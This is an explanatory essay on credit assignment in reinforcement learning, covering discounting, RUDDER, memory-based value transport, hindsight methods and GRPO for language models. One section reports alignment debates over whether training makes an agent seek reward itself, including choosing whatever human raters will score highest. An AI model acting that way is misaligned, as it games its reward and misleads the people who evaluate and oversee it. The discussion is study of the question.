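In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each position can draw directly on earlier ones through attention. Asadulaev and colleagues show that gradients flow back along these connections but not through the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model sampled. They present attention as a bypass that recurrent networks lack. This seems to be a mistake, because in their own formula a recurrent network's next hidden state also depends directly on the current one. A policy gradient still credits sampled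 tokens for their consequences, even though gradients don't flow through them. The reward-to-go already includes each token's effect on later rewards, so backpropagation only has to cover what the network stored internally.

### Does reward strengthen the computations that led to it?

Some AI alignment researchers conclude from this process that a trained agent won't by default make reward its goal. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward instead "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". In his example, a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a can. As it does so, the AI's network is computing where the trash is and how to grab it, so training strengthens those computations. When the AI later learns what the button does, its training hasn't given it a reason to press the button.

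*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) bases an account of values on the same idea. A shard is a computation that activates in certain situations and steers behaviour. Suppose a baby accidentally gets a lollipop onto its tongue. Simple inborn circuitry strengthens the computations that were active over, say, the last 30 seconds, and seeing a red disc then tends to trigger reaching for it. If crying had brought the lollipop within reach, the circuitry also strengthens the tendency to cry, and the two behaviours form a chain. Random movements made in the same period are strengthened too, but Udell expects this "splash damage" not to build up, because such movements are just as likely to precede something bad.

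*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* recommends judging shard theory claim by claim, and the equations can be used to test its claims about credit fairly directly. Splash damage corresponds to undeserved credit in REINFORCE, which does average out. The left-handed agent is an exception, because a shared weight can preserve a useless habit. Udell's 30-second window is a different learning rule from a policy gradient. It would give PREPARE no direct credit for a reward 31 seconds later and would strengthen unit C along with unit A.

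Reward does not always strengthen the computations that led to it. GRAB earns a reward of 1 and becomes weaker. An agent that already prepares in every episode earns 5 each time, and with an accurate critic nothing becomes stronger, because the advantage is 0. In November 2022, Turner corrected his own earlier claim, writing that policy gradients do not in general reinforce the computations that precede a reward, and that reward instead makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The equations support this version, as long as "reward" means reward compared with a baseline.

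Under the corrected claim, REINFORCE makes the agent more likely to prepare in a given state, but it doesn't require the agent to represent the later reward. An agent that had learned only this habit would keep preparing even if the reward of 5 stopped coming after training. Its choice of the larger, later reward therefore shows that the learning rule credited a distant consequence, but not that the agent looks ahead.

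Readers raised several objections to Turner's conclusion about goals in the discussion below his essay. Steve Byrnes argued that reinforcement learning algorithms are too varied for claims about all of them. Turner later limited the essay to policy gradients without a model of the environment, which excludes programs that explicitly search for the plan with the most reward.

Wei Dai described how reward-seeking might emerge anyway. Suppose the agent receives its reward as an input, notices that its behaviour affects the reward, and considers trying to increase it. A small weight change that made the agent more willing to try would then raise its expected reward. Quintin Pope replied that a policy gradient doesn't look ahead in this way, and that the agent would first have to explore in that direction. Matthew Gray countered that if some weight controls how strongly the agent seeks reward,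 backpropagation should find a gradient for it.

Pope is right about actions, since an action the agent never tries earns no credit of its own. Gray is right about internal computations, provided that they affect the probability of actions the agent does try. Unit B shows that these computations don't need to have had influence before. Turner originally wrote that agents which don't think about reward before getting it won't become reward optimizers. He later softened this, saying that existing reward-directed decisions seem to be the most direct route to becoming one.

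Paul Christiano objects that, in an agent that understands the world well, choosing whatever actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour it over time. Turner's answer, from his exchange with Gray, is that simpler habits may form first and leave little gradient for further changes. Once an agent reliably grabs and licks every lollipop it sees, training has little left to improve. In the extreme case, when an agent always takes the best action, its advantages are zero, and training doesn't distinguish between the possible reasons for its choice.

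That defence depends on habits earning all the available reward. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that when people rate an AI's behaviour, the AI can almost always get a slightly higher rating by working out which action they will rate highest. In that case the advantage of reward-directed choices doesn't fall to zero, and the gradient keeps reinforcing them whenever the agent tries them.

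## When does the discount factor make an agent short-sighted?

Discounting makes an agent short-sighted when it shrinks a larger, later reward below a smaller one that comes sooner. In the three-step task, PREPARE is worth 5γ² and GRAB is worth 1, so GRAB is worth more whenever γ is below √0.2, or about 0.447. At γ = 0.4, PREPARE is worth only 0.8, and even an agent with exact values and plenty of exploration will grab in the visible version. Better credit assignment wouldn't help, because grabbing already maximises the agent's discounted return.

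Whether short-sightedness is a fault depends on why the designer chose that γ. Sometimes γ reflects a real preference for early rewards. In other cases, the designer wants the most total reward and lowers γ only because this makes learning easier. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) call the first kind of γ the evaluation discount factor, which is part of the problem and defines how good a policy is. They call the second the guidance discount factor, which is a setting of the algorithm that looks for the policy.

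### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

The usual measure of how far ahead an agent looks is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). This is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, so it equals the value of receiving a reward of 1 at every step forever. Another measure is the half-life, ln 2 / (−ln γ), which is the number of steps after which a reward's weight has halved. The last column below applies to a longer version of the three-step task.

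| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Longest delay at which 5 beats an immediate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 160 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 1,608 |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its weight, and a reward of 100 outweighs an immediate reward of 1 at delays of up to 43 steps.

Both measures are in steps, not seconds. A robot that makes ten decisions a second with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of ten seconds. If its designer doubles the decision rate without changing γ, the horizon drops to five seconds. Restoring the ten-second horizon requires raising γ to about 0.995.

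### Discounting as a preference

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats γ as part of the objective and notes that discounting is optional in tasks that end. In a task that never ends, a γ below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite.

A designer may still want discounting in a task that ends, because it favours speed. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent gains nothing by reaching the goal sooner if the reward there is undiscounted. Some safety proposals deliberately set γ to 0.

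Discounting can make an agent choose a faster plan over a more reliable one. Suppose that success gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and that γ = 0.99. A plan with a 60% chance of success at step 10 scores 0.54, while a plan with a 90% chance at step 60 scores 0.49, so the agent chooses the plan that fails more often. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces this effect to early termination. If every episode had the same length and gave its reward at the end, discounting would scale both scores equally and the agent would choose the more reliable plan.

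A discount factor below 1 can still give the same choice as the undiscounted objective. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that finite-horizon tasks have a critical value below 1, above which any policy that is best with discounting is also best without it. In the three-step task the critical value is 0.447, but if the reward of 5 arrived 1,000 steps after PREPARE, it would be about 0.9984. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) notes that a designer rarely knows the critical value in advance, since it depends on how the environment behaves.

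### How γ differs from λ

Eligibility traces fade by a factor of γλ at each step, so γ and λ are easy to confuse. The traces of an agent with γ = 0.4 and λ = 1 fade at the same rate as those of an agent with γ = 1 and λ = 0.4. In the visible task, the first agent values PREPARE at 0.8 and GRAB at 1, so it grabs. The second agent's estimates settle at 5 and 1, so it prepares. The agents choose differently because changing γ changed the values the agent was learning, while changing λ didn't.

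In the hidden task this difference disappears. The γλ threshold for hidden state applies to both agents, and each ends up with GRAB ahead by 0.2. But the first agent needs a higher γ to fix this, and the second needs a higher λ or a memory of its opening move.

### Why a lower γ can make learning easier

The version of the task with 100 random steps at the end shows the benefit of discounting. The table compares PREPARE's average lead over GRAB with the standard deviation that those steps add to REINFORCE's credit for the opening move.

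| γ | PREPARE's average lead | Noise from the random steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 3.90 | 6.40 |
| 0.9 | 3.05 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.45 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.07 |

Lowering γ from 1 to 0.9 removes about five sixths of the noise but only a quarter of the right action's lead in credit. At γ = 0.7, the lead is three times the noise. At γ = 0.4, almost no noise remains, but the wrong action gets more credit.

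Discounting uses how soon a reward follows an action as a proxy for how much the action contributed to it. This works well here because the reward that matters comes before the noise. *Is temporal discounting all you need?* (Budiono, 2022) describes a student whose decision to study for Friday's quiz also gets credit for an enjoyable dinner on Thursday. Discounting would make this problem worse, because the dinner comes before the quiz and is discounted less.

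Learning also tends to be more stable with a lower γ. When an agent bootstraps, each full round of updates to a table of values multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In the worst case, halving the error takes about 7 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 693 at γ = 0.999.

Neural networks make the problem worse. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) tested TD3, an actor-critic method for continuous control, on a task of limited length and found that it failed when γ was above 0.99. The paper proposed keeping γ low and learning a replacement reward, so that an agent with a short horizon would still maximize the original total reward. The supervisor who gives a reward of 2 immediately for PREPARE uses the same idea. The method raised the average score at γ = 0.99 from about 3,200 to 3,400, but the replacement reward became harder to learn as γ fell.

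This trade-off still appears in recent work. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a network learned to adjust a genetic algorithm's settings while the algorithm ran. Higher discount factors tended to make learning less stable and results worse, even though they should have helped the network plan over long runs.

### Short horizons and inaccurate models

A shorter horizon can also lead to better decisions when the agent has little data. Suppose that PREPARE leads to the reward of 5 only 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.5 and GRAB is the better choice. An agent that has tried PREPARE twice has a 19% chance of having seen the 5 at least once. If it has, it estimates PREPARE's undiscounted value at 2.5 or 5 and wrongly prefers it. With γ = 0.6, the estimate of 2.5 shrinks to 0.9, and the agent makes this mistake only if both tries led to the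 5, which happens 1% of the time. However, if PREPARE led to the 5 half the time, the same γ would make even an agent with perfect information wrongly choose GRAB.

Jiang and colleagues studied this effect in agents that estimate a model of the environment from data, compute the best policy for that model, and follow it in the real environment. They explain it as overfitting, in which a method with too many options picks one that fits the noise in its data. For fixed rewards, they counted the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, apart from ties, because the agent always takes the largest immediate reward. Raising γ never removes a policy from this set. With 10 states and 2 actions, the set eventually includes at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, unless the agent can get the maximum reward in every state.

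Their bound on the reward lost has two parts. The first comes from using a guidance discount factor γ below the evaluation discount factor γₑ:

(γₑ − γ)Rmax / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ))

Rmax is the largest possible reward. The first part falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The second part comes from errors in the model. It grows with γ and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state. Together, the two parts suggest that an intermediate γ is usually best and that the best value rises with the amount of data.

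To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with 10 states and 2 actions, using an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. For each task, they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, ranging from 5 to 50 random ten-step runs. The best guidance discount factor rose with the amount of data, as predicted, but on average it stayed well below 0.99 even with 50 runs. Choosing γ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from the model, performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ for each size.

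They found the same pattern in a planner that had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of futures. An intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later found that the set of possibly optimal policies seems to grow gradually with γ, so small changes in γ give fine control over overfitting. In *POMRL* (2022), the best horizon also lengthened when the agent had better prior knowledge of the environment.

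### Discounting as regularization

Regularization is any measure that discourages a learner from fitting its data too closely. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that lowering γ in TD learning amounts to a familiar kind of regularization. Take the TD error at a reduced γ and multiply it by γₑ/γ:

(γₑ/γ)(r + γV(s′) − V(s)) = (γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s)

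The first three terms on the right are an ordinary TD error at the full discount factor, with the reward scaled up. The last term shrinks the estimate towards zero, as a penalty of ((γₑ − γ)/2γ)V(s)² would. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 is therefore the same as keeping 0.99, scaling the rewards up by 10%, reducing the learning rate to match, and adding a penalty of 0.05V(s)².

Amit and colleagues then measured how well agents estimated values on small random grids, averaging over 1,000 tasks. Lowering γ helped considerably when the data set was small. It helped more when the data covered the states evenly. This fits the equation, because the agent applies the penalty only in states it visits. Lowering γ also helped more when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid, which made a short run less representative.

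Leaving γ at 0.99 and adding an ordinary penalty on the size of the learned parameters reduced the error about as much as lowering γ did. In these small tasks, the benefit therefore came from shrinking noisy estimates, and the designer could have achieved it without shortening the horizon.

### Lengthening the horizon during training

If the best horizon grows with experience, it makes sense to start with a low γ and raise it. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes games of about 45 minutes and 20,000 decisions. The team measured the horizon in game time, as 0.133 seconds per step divided by 1 − γ, and lengthened it from 60 seconds to 840 during training, which corresponds to raising γ from about 0.9978 to 0.99984. At the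 start of a 45-minute game, a reward for the final win has about 4% of its weight under the longer horizon and practically none under the shorter one. Additional rewards, such as for collecting resources, gave the system earlier feedback. An OpenAI post from 2018 describes a similar schedule in an earlier run, with the half-life of rewards rising from 46 seconds to five minutes.

In a separate experiment, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate, with diminishing returns, up to the longest they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes. They concluded that their method could assign credit accurately over delays that long.

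The win rate is indirect evidence for that conclusion. The system kept λ at 0.95, so the direct credit from later TD errors faded over about 20 steps, or less than three seconds. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports that gradients passed back through only 16 steps, so credit for events minutes away had to come mainly through the critic's estimates. The longest horizon also wasn't essential, because a second training run that raised the horizon only from 180 to 360 seconds produced an agent that won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

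### Training on one objective and reporting another

Researchers usually train agents on discounted return and then report undiscounted scores. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) uses Atari games as its main example. The undiscounted score allows comparisons between agents trained with different discount factors, but most of those agents didn't learn to maximize it. An agent trained on the three-step task with γ = 0.4 could maximize its discounted return and still score only 1 out of 5. A reader who saw only the score might blame the learning rule. Castro recommends that papers state both the training and evaluation discount factors, and use the same evaluation discount factor for all the algorithms they compare.

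### Choosing γ, or doing without it

The default discount factors can be too low for some tasks and harmless in others. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared a planner that considers only reward with one that also values information, at discount factors from 0.9 to 1. On a task that needed little information, both planners succeeded at least 99% of the time at every discount factor. On two other tasks, the agent had to make several observations before acting. At 0.99, the planner that values information had a higher success rate on both, by 7 percentage points on one and 22 on the other. At 0.9 and 0.95, it lost this advantage because discounting reduced the value of later observations too much.

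Most deep reinforcement learning still uses a single fixed γ, according to *AdaGamma* (2026), which instead learns a discount factor that varies with the state. In the version of the three-step task with 100 random steps, the ideal γ would be 1 until COLLECT and 0 afterwards. PREPARE would keep its full lead of 4, and the noise would vanish. But to find that setting, the agent has to learn where the consequences of its opening move end, which is itself a credit assignment problem. For language models that give a single response, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends no discounting.

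In tasks that never end, an agent can maximize its average reward per step instead of a discounted sum, so there is no γ to choose. If the three-step task repeated forever, always preparing would earn an average of 5/3 per step and always grabbing would earn 1/3. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) evaluates agents by this average, but the algorithms it tests still train with discounting. *EVAL* (2025) cites several studies in which methods that maximize the average directly did better than discounted ones on simulated robots. These methods remove discounting as a cause of short-sightedness, but they can still make bootstrapping errors, so a one-step average-reward learner would still prefer GRAB in the hidden task.

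## How can credit cross delays of hundreds or thousands of steps?

Suppose the reward of 5 in the three-step task arrives 1,000 steps after PREPARE, and every WAIT step in between gives +1 or −1 at random, whatever the opening move was. GRAB still gives 1 immediately. Preparing is still worth 4 more than grabbing on average, but all the standard learning rules now have trouble crediting PREPARE for the 5.

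### Why the standard methods weaken

One-step TD learning moves credit back one step per episode, so PREPARE gets nothing from the 5 until the agent has prepared 1,001 times. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, proved how small that first credit is. If all values start at 0 and the only reward R comes at the end, an action i steps before the end gets a first update of

αⁱ⁺¹R

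With a learning rate of 0.1, the first credit to reach PREPARE is the reward multiplied by 10⁻¹⁰⁰¹. The theorem also covers eligibility traces, which also fade. At λ = 0.99 and γ = 1, a trace keeps about 0.004% of its strength after 1,000 steps.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that TD needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. This goes further than the theorem, because later updates are much larger than the first. If the agent prepares in every episode and the WAIT steps give no reward, PREPARE overtakes GRAB after about 9,800 episodes. That is slow, but the number of episodes grows roughly in proportion to the delay. Their claim, however, is about the general case in which routes vary, and it excludes agents that always follow the same route. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a milder estimate for one-step TD with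 a table of values. In an episode of T steps, credit reaches the first state after on the order of T episodes and T² updates.

Complete returns avoid this slow passage. REINFORCE credits PREPARE with the full 5 in the first episode, but it also credits PREPARE with the sum of the 999 random rewards, which has a standard deviation of about 32. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, worked out what such unrelated rewards do to a policy gradient:

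signal-to-noise ratio ≈ ‖average update‖² / (C × variance of unrelated rewards + variance of the update without them)

C doesn't depend on the rewards. The sum of ten times as many random rewards has ten times the variance, so the agent needs about ten times as many episodes for an equally reliable update. With 999 random rewards instead of 100, it takes about 1,000 episodes instead of 100 to put the average update two standard errors from zero. The delay itself doesn't slow REINFORCE here. If the WAIT steps gave no reward, it would need no more episodes to learn over 1,000 steps than over two.

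### Moving the reward to an earlier step

A designer who knows that PREPARE matters could reward it immediately, but extra rewards can change which policy is best. A bonus of 5 for GRAB, for example, would make grabbing worth 6. Potential-based shaping adds rewards in a way that rules this out. The designer chooses a number Φ(s), called the potential, for each state, with 0 for the end of the episode. Each step's reward then increases by

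γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. With γ = 1, these additions cancel over the episode and leave only −Φ for the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. All policies shift by the same amount, so the best one stays the best.

In the visible three-step task, suppose the states after PREPARE have a potential of 5 and all other states have 0. PREPARE then earns 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 immediately, and COLLECT earns 5 + 0 − 5 = 0. The total is still 5, but the agent receives it without the delay. However, these potentials are the true values of the later states, so a designer who could write them down would already have solved the hard part of the problem.

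RUDDER learns where to put the reward from finished episodes:

1. A recurrent network reads each episode and learns to predict the total return at every step, using only what has happened so far.
2. Each step receives the change in the prediction at that step as its new reward.
3. A correction at the end covers any gap between the predicted and actual return, so the episode keeps its total.
4. The agent learns from the new rewards by an ordinary method, such as Q-learning or PPO.

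In the three-step task, a trained network predicts 5 as soon as it reads PREPARE and doesn't change its prediction afterwards. PREPARE therefore gets the whole 5, and WAIT and COLLECT get 0. In the long version, each random reward changes the prediction only when it arrives, so none of that noise reaches PREPARE. With a perfect redistribution, the expected future reward after any step is zero, so the agent can compare actions by their average immediate rewards.

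The network can also predict the return correctly without moving the reward early enough. In the visible version, the last state still shows whether the agent prepared, so the network could leave its prediction unchanged at PREPARE and update it only at that state, which would leave the 5 at the end. Arjona-Medina and colleagues counter this by giving the network the changes between consecutive steps, so that a late state can't show everything that happened before it.

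The Trace-Back task resembles the choice between GRAB and PREPARE. On a grid, moving up and then right gives a reward of −50 at the second step and 150 at the end. Any other first two moves give 50 at the second step and nothing later. The table shows the average number of episodes each method needed to solve the task, defined as reaching an average return above 90 out of 100.

| Method | Delay of 10 steps | Delay of 20 steps |
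|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | 48,158 | 273,061 |
| Q(λ) | 44,017 | 186,874 |
| Fastest form of potential-based shaping | 10,982 | 35,852 |
| RUDDER (two versions) | 906 and 1,186 | 1,049 and 1,159 |

Doubling the delay barely changed the number of episodes RUDDER needed, but it roughly quadrupled the number Q(λ) needed. That looks more like quadratic growth than the exponential growth Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe. They left Monte Carlo learning, which uses complete returns, out of this comparison, although they acknowledge that it solves the task very fast. They did test it on another task, where the first action determines the expected reward and a long run of chance events follows. When the delay in that task increased from 10 to 50 steps, the number of episodes needed rose from about 10,900 to 73,200 for Monte Carlo learning and from about 3,500 to 3,900 for RUDDER.

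These delays are still short. A harder test added RUDDER to PPO on 52 Atari games, with the network reading about 500 frames at a time. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and the PPO baseline in 23. The paper reports the clearest gains in games with delayed rewards, such as Bowling.

Like the simpler learning rules, RUDDER needs some successful episodes to learn from. Its recurrent network also has trouble with very long sequences, and its prediction errors can create false rewards. Later methods divide the return in simpler ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes IRCR, which spreads the return evenly over all steps, much like Minsky's equal split. Another method, RRD, fits the rewards of randomly chosen steps to the episode's total.

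### Sending value back through memory

Hung and colleagues designed Temporal Value Transport (TVT) for agents with an external memory. At every step, the agent stores a compressed record of its situation. Later, it retrieves the records most relevant to its current position and uses them to choose actions and estimate values. If the agent needs a record from an earlier moment to predict a reward, that moment may have helped to cause the reward. TVT uses the retrieval to assign credit:

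1. The algorithm looks for steps at which the agent retrieves a memory strongly enough to pass a threshold.
2. It takes the critic's value estimate from the step after the retrieval.
3. It multiplies this estimate by a constant, such as 0.9, and adds it to the rewards of the remembered steps, in proportion to how much attention each one received. It leaves out recent steps, which ordinary learning can already reach.
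4. The agent trains on the altered rewards, with ordinary discounting.

Near the end of the long task, the critic can predict the reward of 5 only if the agent remembers its opening move. If the retrieval focuses entirely on that move, TVT adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward for PREPARE. The agent can keep γ low, so most of the random rewards in between hardly count.

Hung and colleagues tested this in simulated 3D rooms, with two tasks that separate memory from credit assignment. In Passive Visual Match, the agent starts in front of a coloured square, then spends 30 seconds, or about 450 steps, collecting apples in another room. At the end, it earns 10 points for choosing the matching square out of four and 1 point for any other. The agent has to remember the colour, but no early decision needs credit, because it sees the square whatever it does. A memory agent without TVT solved this task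 with γ = 0.96, an effective horizon of only 25 steps.

In Active Visual Match, the agent has to search a two-room maze for the square, and searching earns nothing until the choice at the end. Each apple is worth 5 points, and the apple total has a standard deviation of about 25, much more than the 10 points for a correct match. The same memory agent with γ = 0.96 didn't learn to search and scored about 4.5 at the end, while random choices would average 3.25. With TVT, the agent reliably found the square and learned to choose the match. It also learned when the apple phase lasted 60 seconds.

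A third task, Key-to-Door, tests credit assignment without requiring the agent to use memory when choosing actions. The agent must pick up a key early to open a door later, but its best move at the door is to walk forward whether or not it remembers the key. An agent with γ = 1 and no external memory learned to fetch the key when the apple rewards varied little, and did worse as they varied more. This variance was a bigger obstacle than the delay, as the signal-to-noise formula predicts.

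*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni et al., 2023) drew the same distinction for transformers, using tasks that set the memory length and the credit assignment length separately. Transformers helped agents remember observations from as many as 1,500 steps earlier but didn't improve long-term credit assignment, so a longer memory does not by itself let an agent assign credit across longer delays.

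TVT can credit the wrong moments, because a memory may help predict a reward without being related to its cause. Suppose a lamp at the start of the long task shows whether COLLECT will earn a reward, and the agent can glance at it. If the agent later retrieves that glance to predict the reward of 5, TVT rewards glancing, although glancing didn't affect the reward. Potential-based shaping would later subtract such a bonus, but TVT doesn't. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that TVT therefore doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. On a set of ordinary tasks without long delays, the agent generally did about as well with TVT as without it, but slightly worse on one.

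### Asking whether the reward would have come anyway

The hindsight advantage in the first section compares an action's probability before and after the return is known. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, also proposed a version that makes this comparison separately for each later state. It multiplies each later reward by the ratio

P(a | s, s′) / π(a | s)

where s′ is the state in which the reward arrives. A ratio above 1 means that action a made this state more likely. If the ratio is 1 for every action, the choice made no difference, and the reward leaves the policy unchanged. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that a network can learn the numerator by ordinary supervised learning. It sees a state and a later state and predicts which action the agent took in the first one.

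Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, identified a problem with this approach. A detailed state reveals so much about the past that almost every earlier action seems to have contributed to it. Their method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), asks instead how much an action contributed to the reward itself, or to an encoding of whatever produced it. For a rewarding outcome u, the contribution coefficient is

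w = P(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

The table compares the coefficients that the two methods give PREPARE for each kind of later reward on the long task, when the agent prepares half the time. The state-based coefficients are the ratio minus 1, which makes them comparable to the other method's.

| Later reward | State-based, visible | State-based, hidden | COCOA, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random +1 or −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
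| The 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the visible version, every later state shows that the agent prepared, so the state-based method credits PREPARE with all 999 random rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the state-based method is equivalent to REINFORCE and just as noisy. In the hidden version, the final state looks the same after either opening move. PREPARE therefore gets no credit for the 5, and the agent learns to grab. COCOA avoids both errors, because only the 5 is more likely after PREPARE.

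In the COCOA paper's own key-to-door test, COCOA continued to perform well as the distance between picking up the key and opening the door increased, while the state-based method and the standard baselines got worse. In a branching environment, the state-based method's updates had as much variance as REINFORCE's when different routes never led to the same state. The variance fell as the routes overlapped more.

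These results depend on accurate coefficients, which the agent has to learn from data. Suppose the agent prepares 5% of the time, but the network estimates the probability of PREPARE at 6% after a random reward. The coefficient is then 0.2 instead of 0, and the same error can affect hundreds of rewards in one episode. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) also discusses the practical difficulty of estimating the hindsight ratio. COCOA has a further problem when unrelated events give the same amount of reward. If a WAIT step sometimes gave 5 by chance, COCOA would need to encode more than the amount to distinguish that reward from the 5 that PREPARE earned.

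### Separating skill from luck

Li and colleagues assign credit by replaying an episode with different actions. They use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, and treat each action as a player. They replace a random subset of the actions with new ones drawn from a baseline policy, usually the agent's own, and simulate what would have happened. The replay keeps the original chance events while its states and actions match those of the original episode, and otherwise draws new ones. Repeating this with different subsets shows how much each action contributed to the return.

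Suppose COLLECT gives 10 or 0 after PREPARE, depending on a coin toss, and the half-and-half agent prepares and gets 10. A replay with the same coin toss gives 10 if the agent draws PREPARE again and 1 if it draws GRAB. The average is 5.5, so PREPARE's credit is 10 − 5.5 = 4.5. After an unlucky toss, the average is 0.5 and PREPARE's credit is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. REINFORCE with an exact baseline would give +7 and −3. Both methods give PREPARE an average credit of +2, but replaying halves the difference between lucky and unlucky tosses.

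Li and colleagues' main test has 100 steps. The first action leads to either a skill branch, where the final action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, or a luck branch, where chance alone determines it. State-based hindsight fails because both branches end with the same observation, as in the hidden version of the three-step task. Without added noise, several older methods did at least as well as ϕ-PPO, which combines the new credits with PPO. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, ϕ-PPO had the highest success rate, and both PPO and REINFORCE failed.

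The luck branch has one decision that matters and the skill branch has two. A second task, Combinatorial Lock, requires the right action at every step, and each step offers a shortcut to an immediate reward worth about half the final one. Li and colleagues gave every method a recording of one successful episode so that exploration wouldn't decide the result. All the older methods, including RUDDER and COCOA, collapsed by the time chains reached 15 steps. The only method that scaled beyond 10 steps was ϕ-PPO with a replay buffer that favours important parts of episodes, and its performance also declined in the longest chains, of up to 25 steps. Long chains are difficult for this method because randomly changing actions nearly always breaks the successful sequence, so most replays don't earn the final reward.

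The replays also take a lot of computation. In the lock task, ϕ-PPO needed fewer real episodes than the other methods, but it ran 16 replays for each one, so it didn't save simulation steps overall. The method also needs a way to simulate the results of other actions. This is easier with language models, because a program can restart one from any point in a text, and several methods for training them use such restarts to assign credit.

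## How is credit spread when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, developers often give a language model a single reward at the end of its response. GRPO, a widely used method, spreads that reward evenly over the whole response, so the first step gets as much credit as the last. PPO can use a critic to assign credit to each step separately, but with its usual settings, the final reward fades well before it reaches the early steps of a long response.

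### Tokens and turns

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token counts as an action. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each action adds one token to it. For a mathematics problem, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of, say, 1 or 0. Developers commonly set γ to 1, so a delayed reward counts as much as an immediate one.

An agent that uses tools also works on a slower time scale. It writes a response, a program carries out the command in it, and the agent reads the result before writing again. Each such exchange is a turn. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, gives these typical lengths:

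| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (such as AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated household chores and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

A written solution resembles the visible version of the three-step task, because the opening move is still in the text when the reward arrives. Tasks that involve tools can resemble the hidden version. For example, an agent that queries a database sees the results of its queries but not the rest of the database.

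### GRPO: one number for every token

DeepSeek researchers introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024, in a paper on their DeepSeekMath model. It has no critic. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the learning rule compares each response's reward R with the rest of the group. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, write the advantage of response i as

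Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Some versions leave out the division. Either way, every token in a response gets the same Âᵢ. With the division, if two of eight responses are correct, each token in the correct ones gets +1.73 and each token in the wrong ones gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

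In the three-step task, a group that prepares half the time has a mean return of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. PREPARE, WAIT and COLLECT each get an advantage of +1 when the agent prepares, while GRAB and the steps after it each get −1. PREPARE gets full credit however far away the reward is. As with REINFORCE, the hidden version gives the same result. GRPO is therefore imprecise but not myopic within the episode, though it does not account for consequences after the episode ends.

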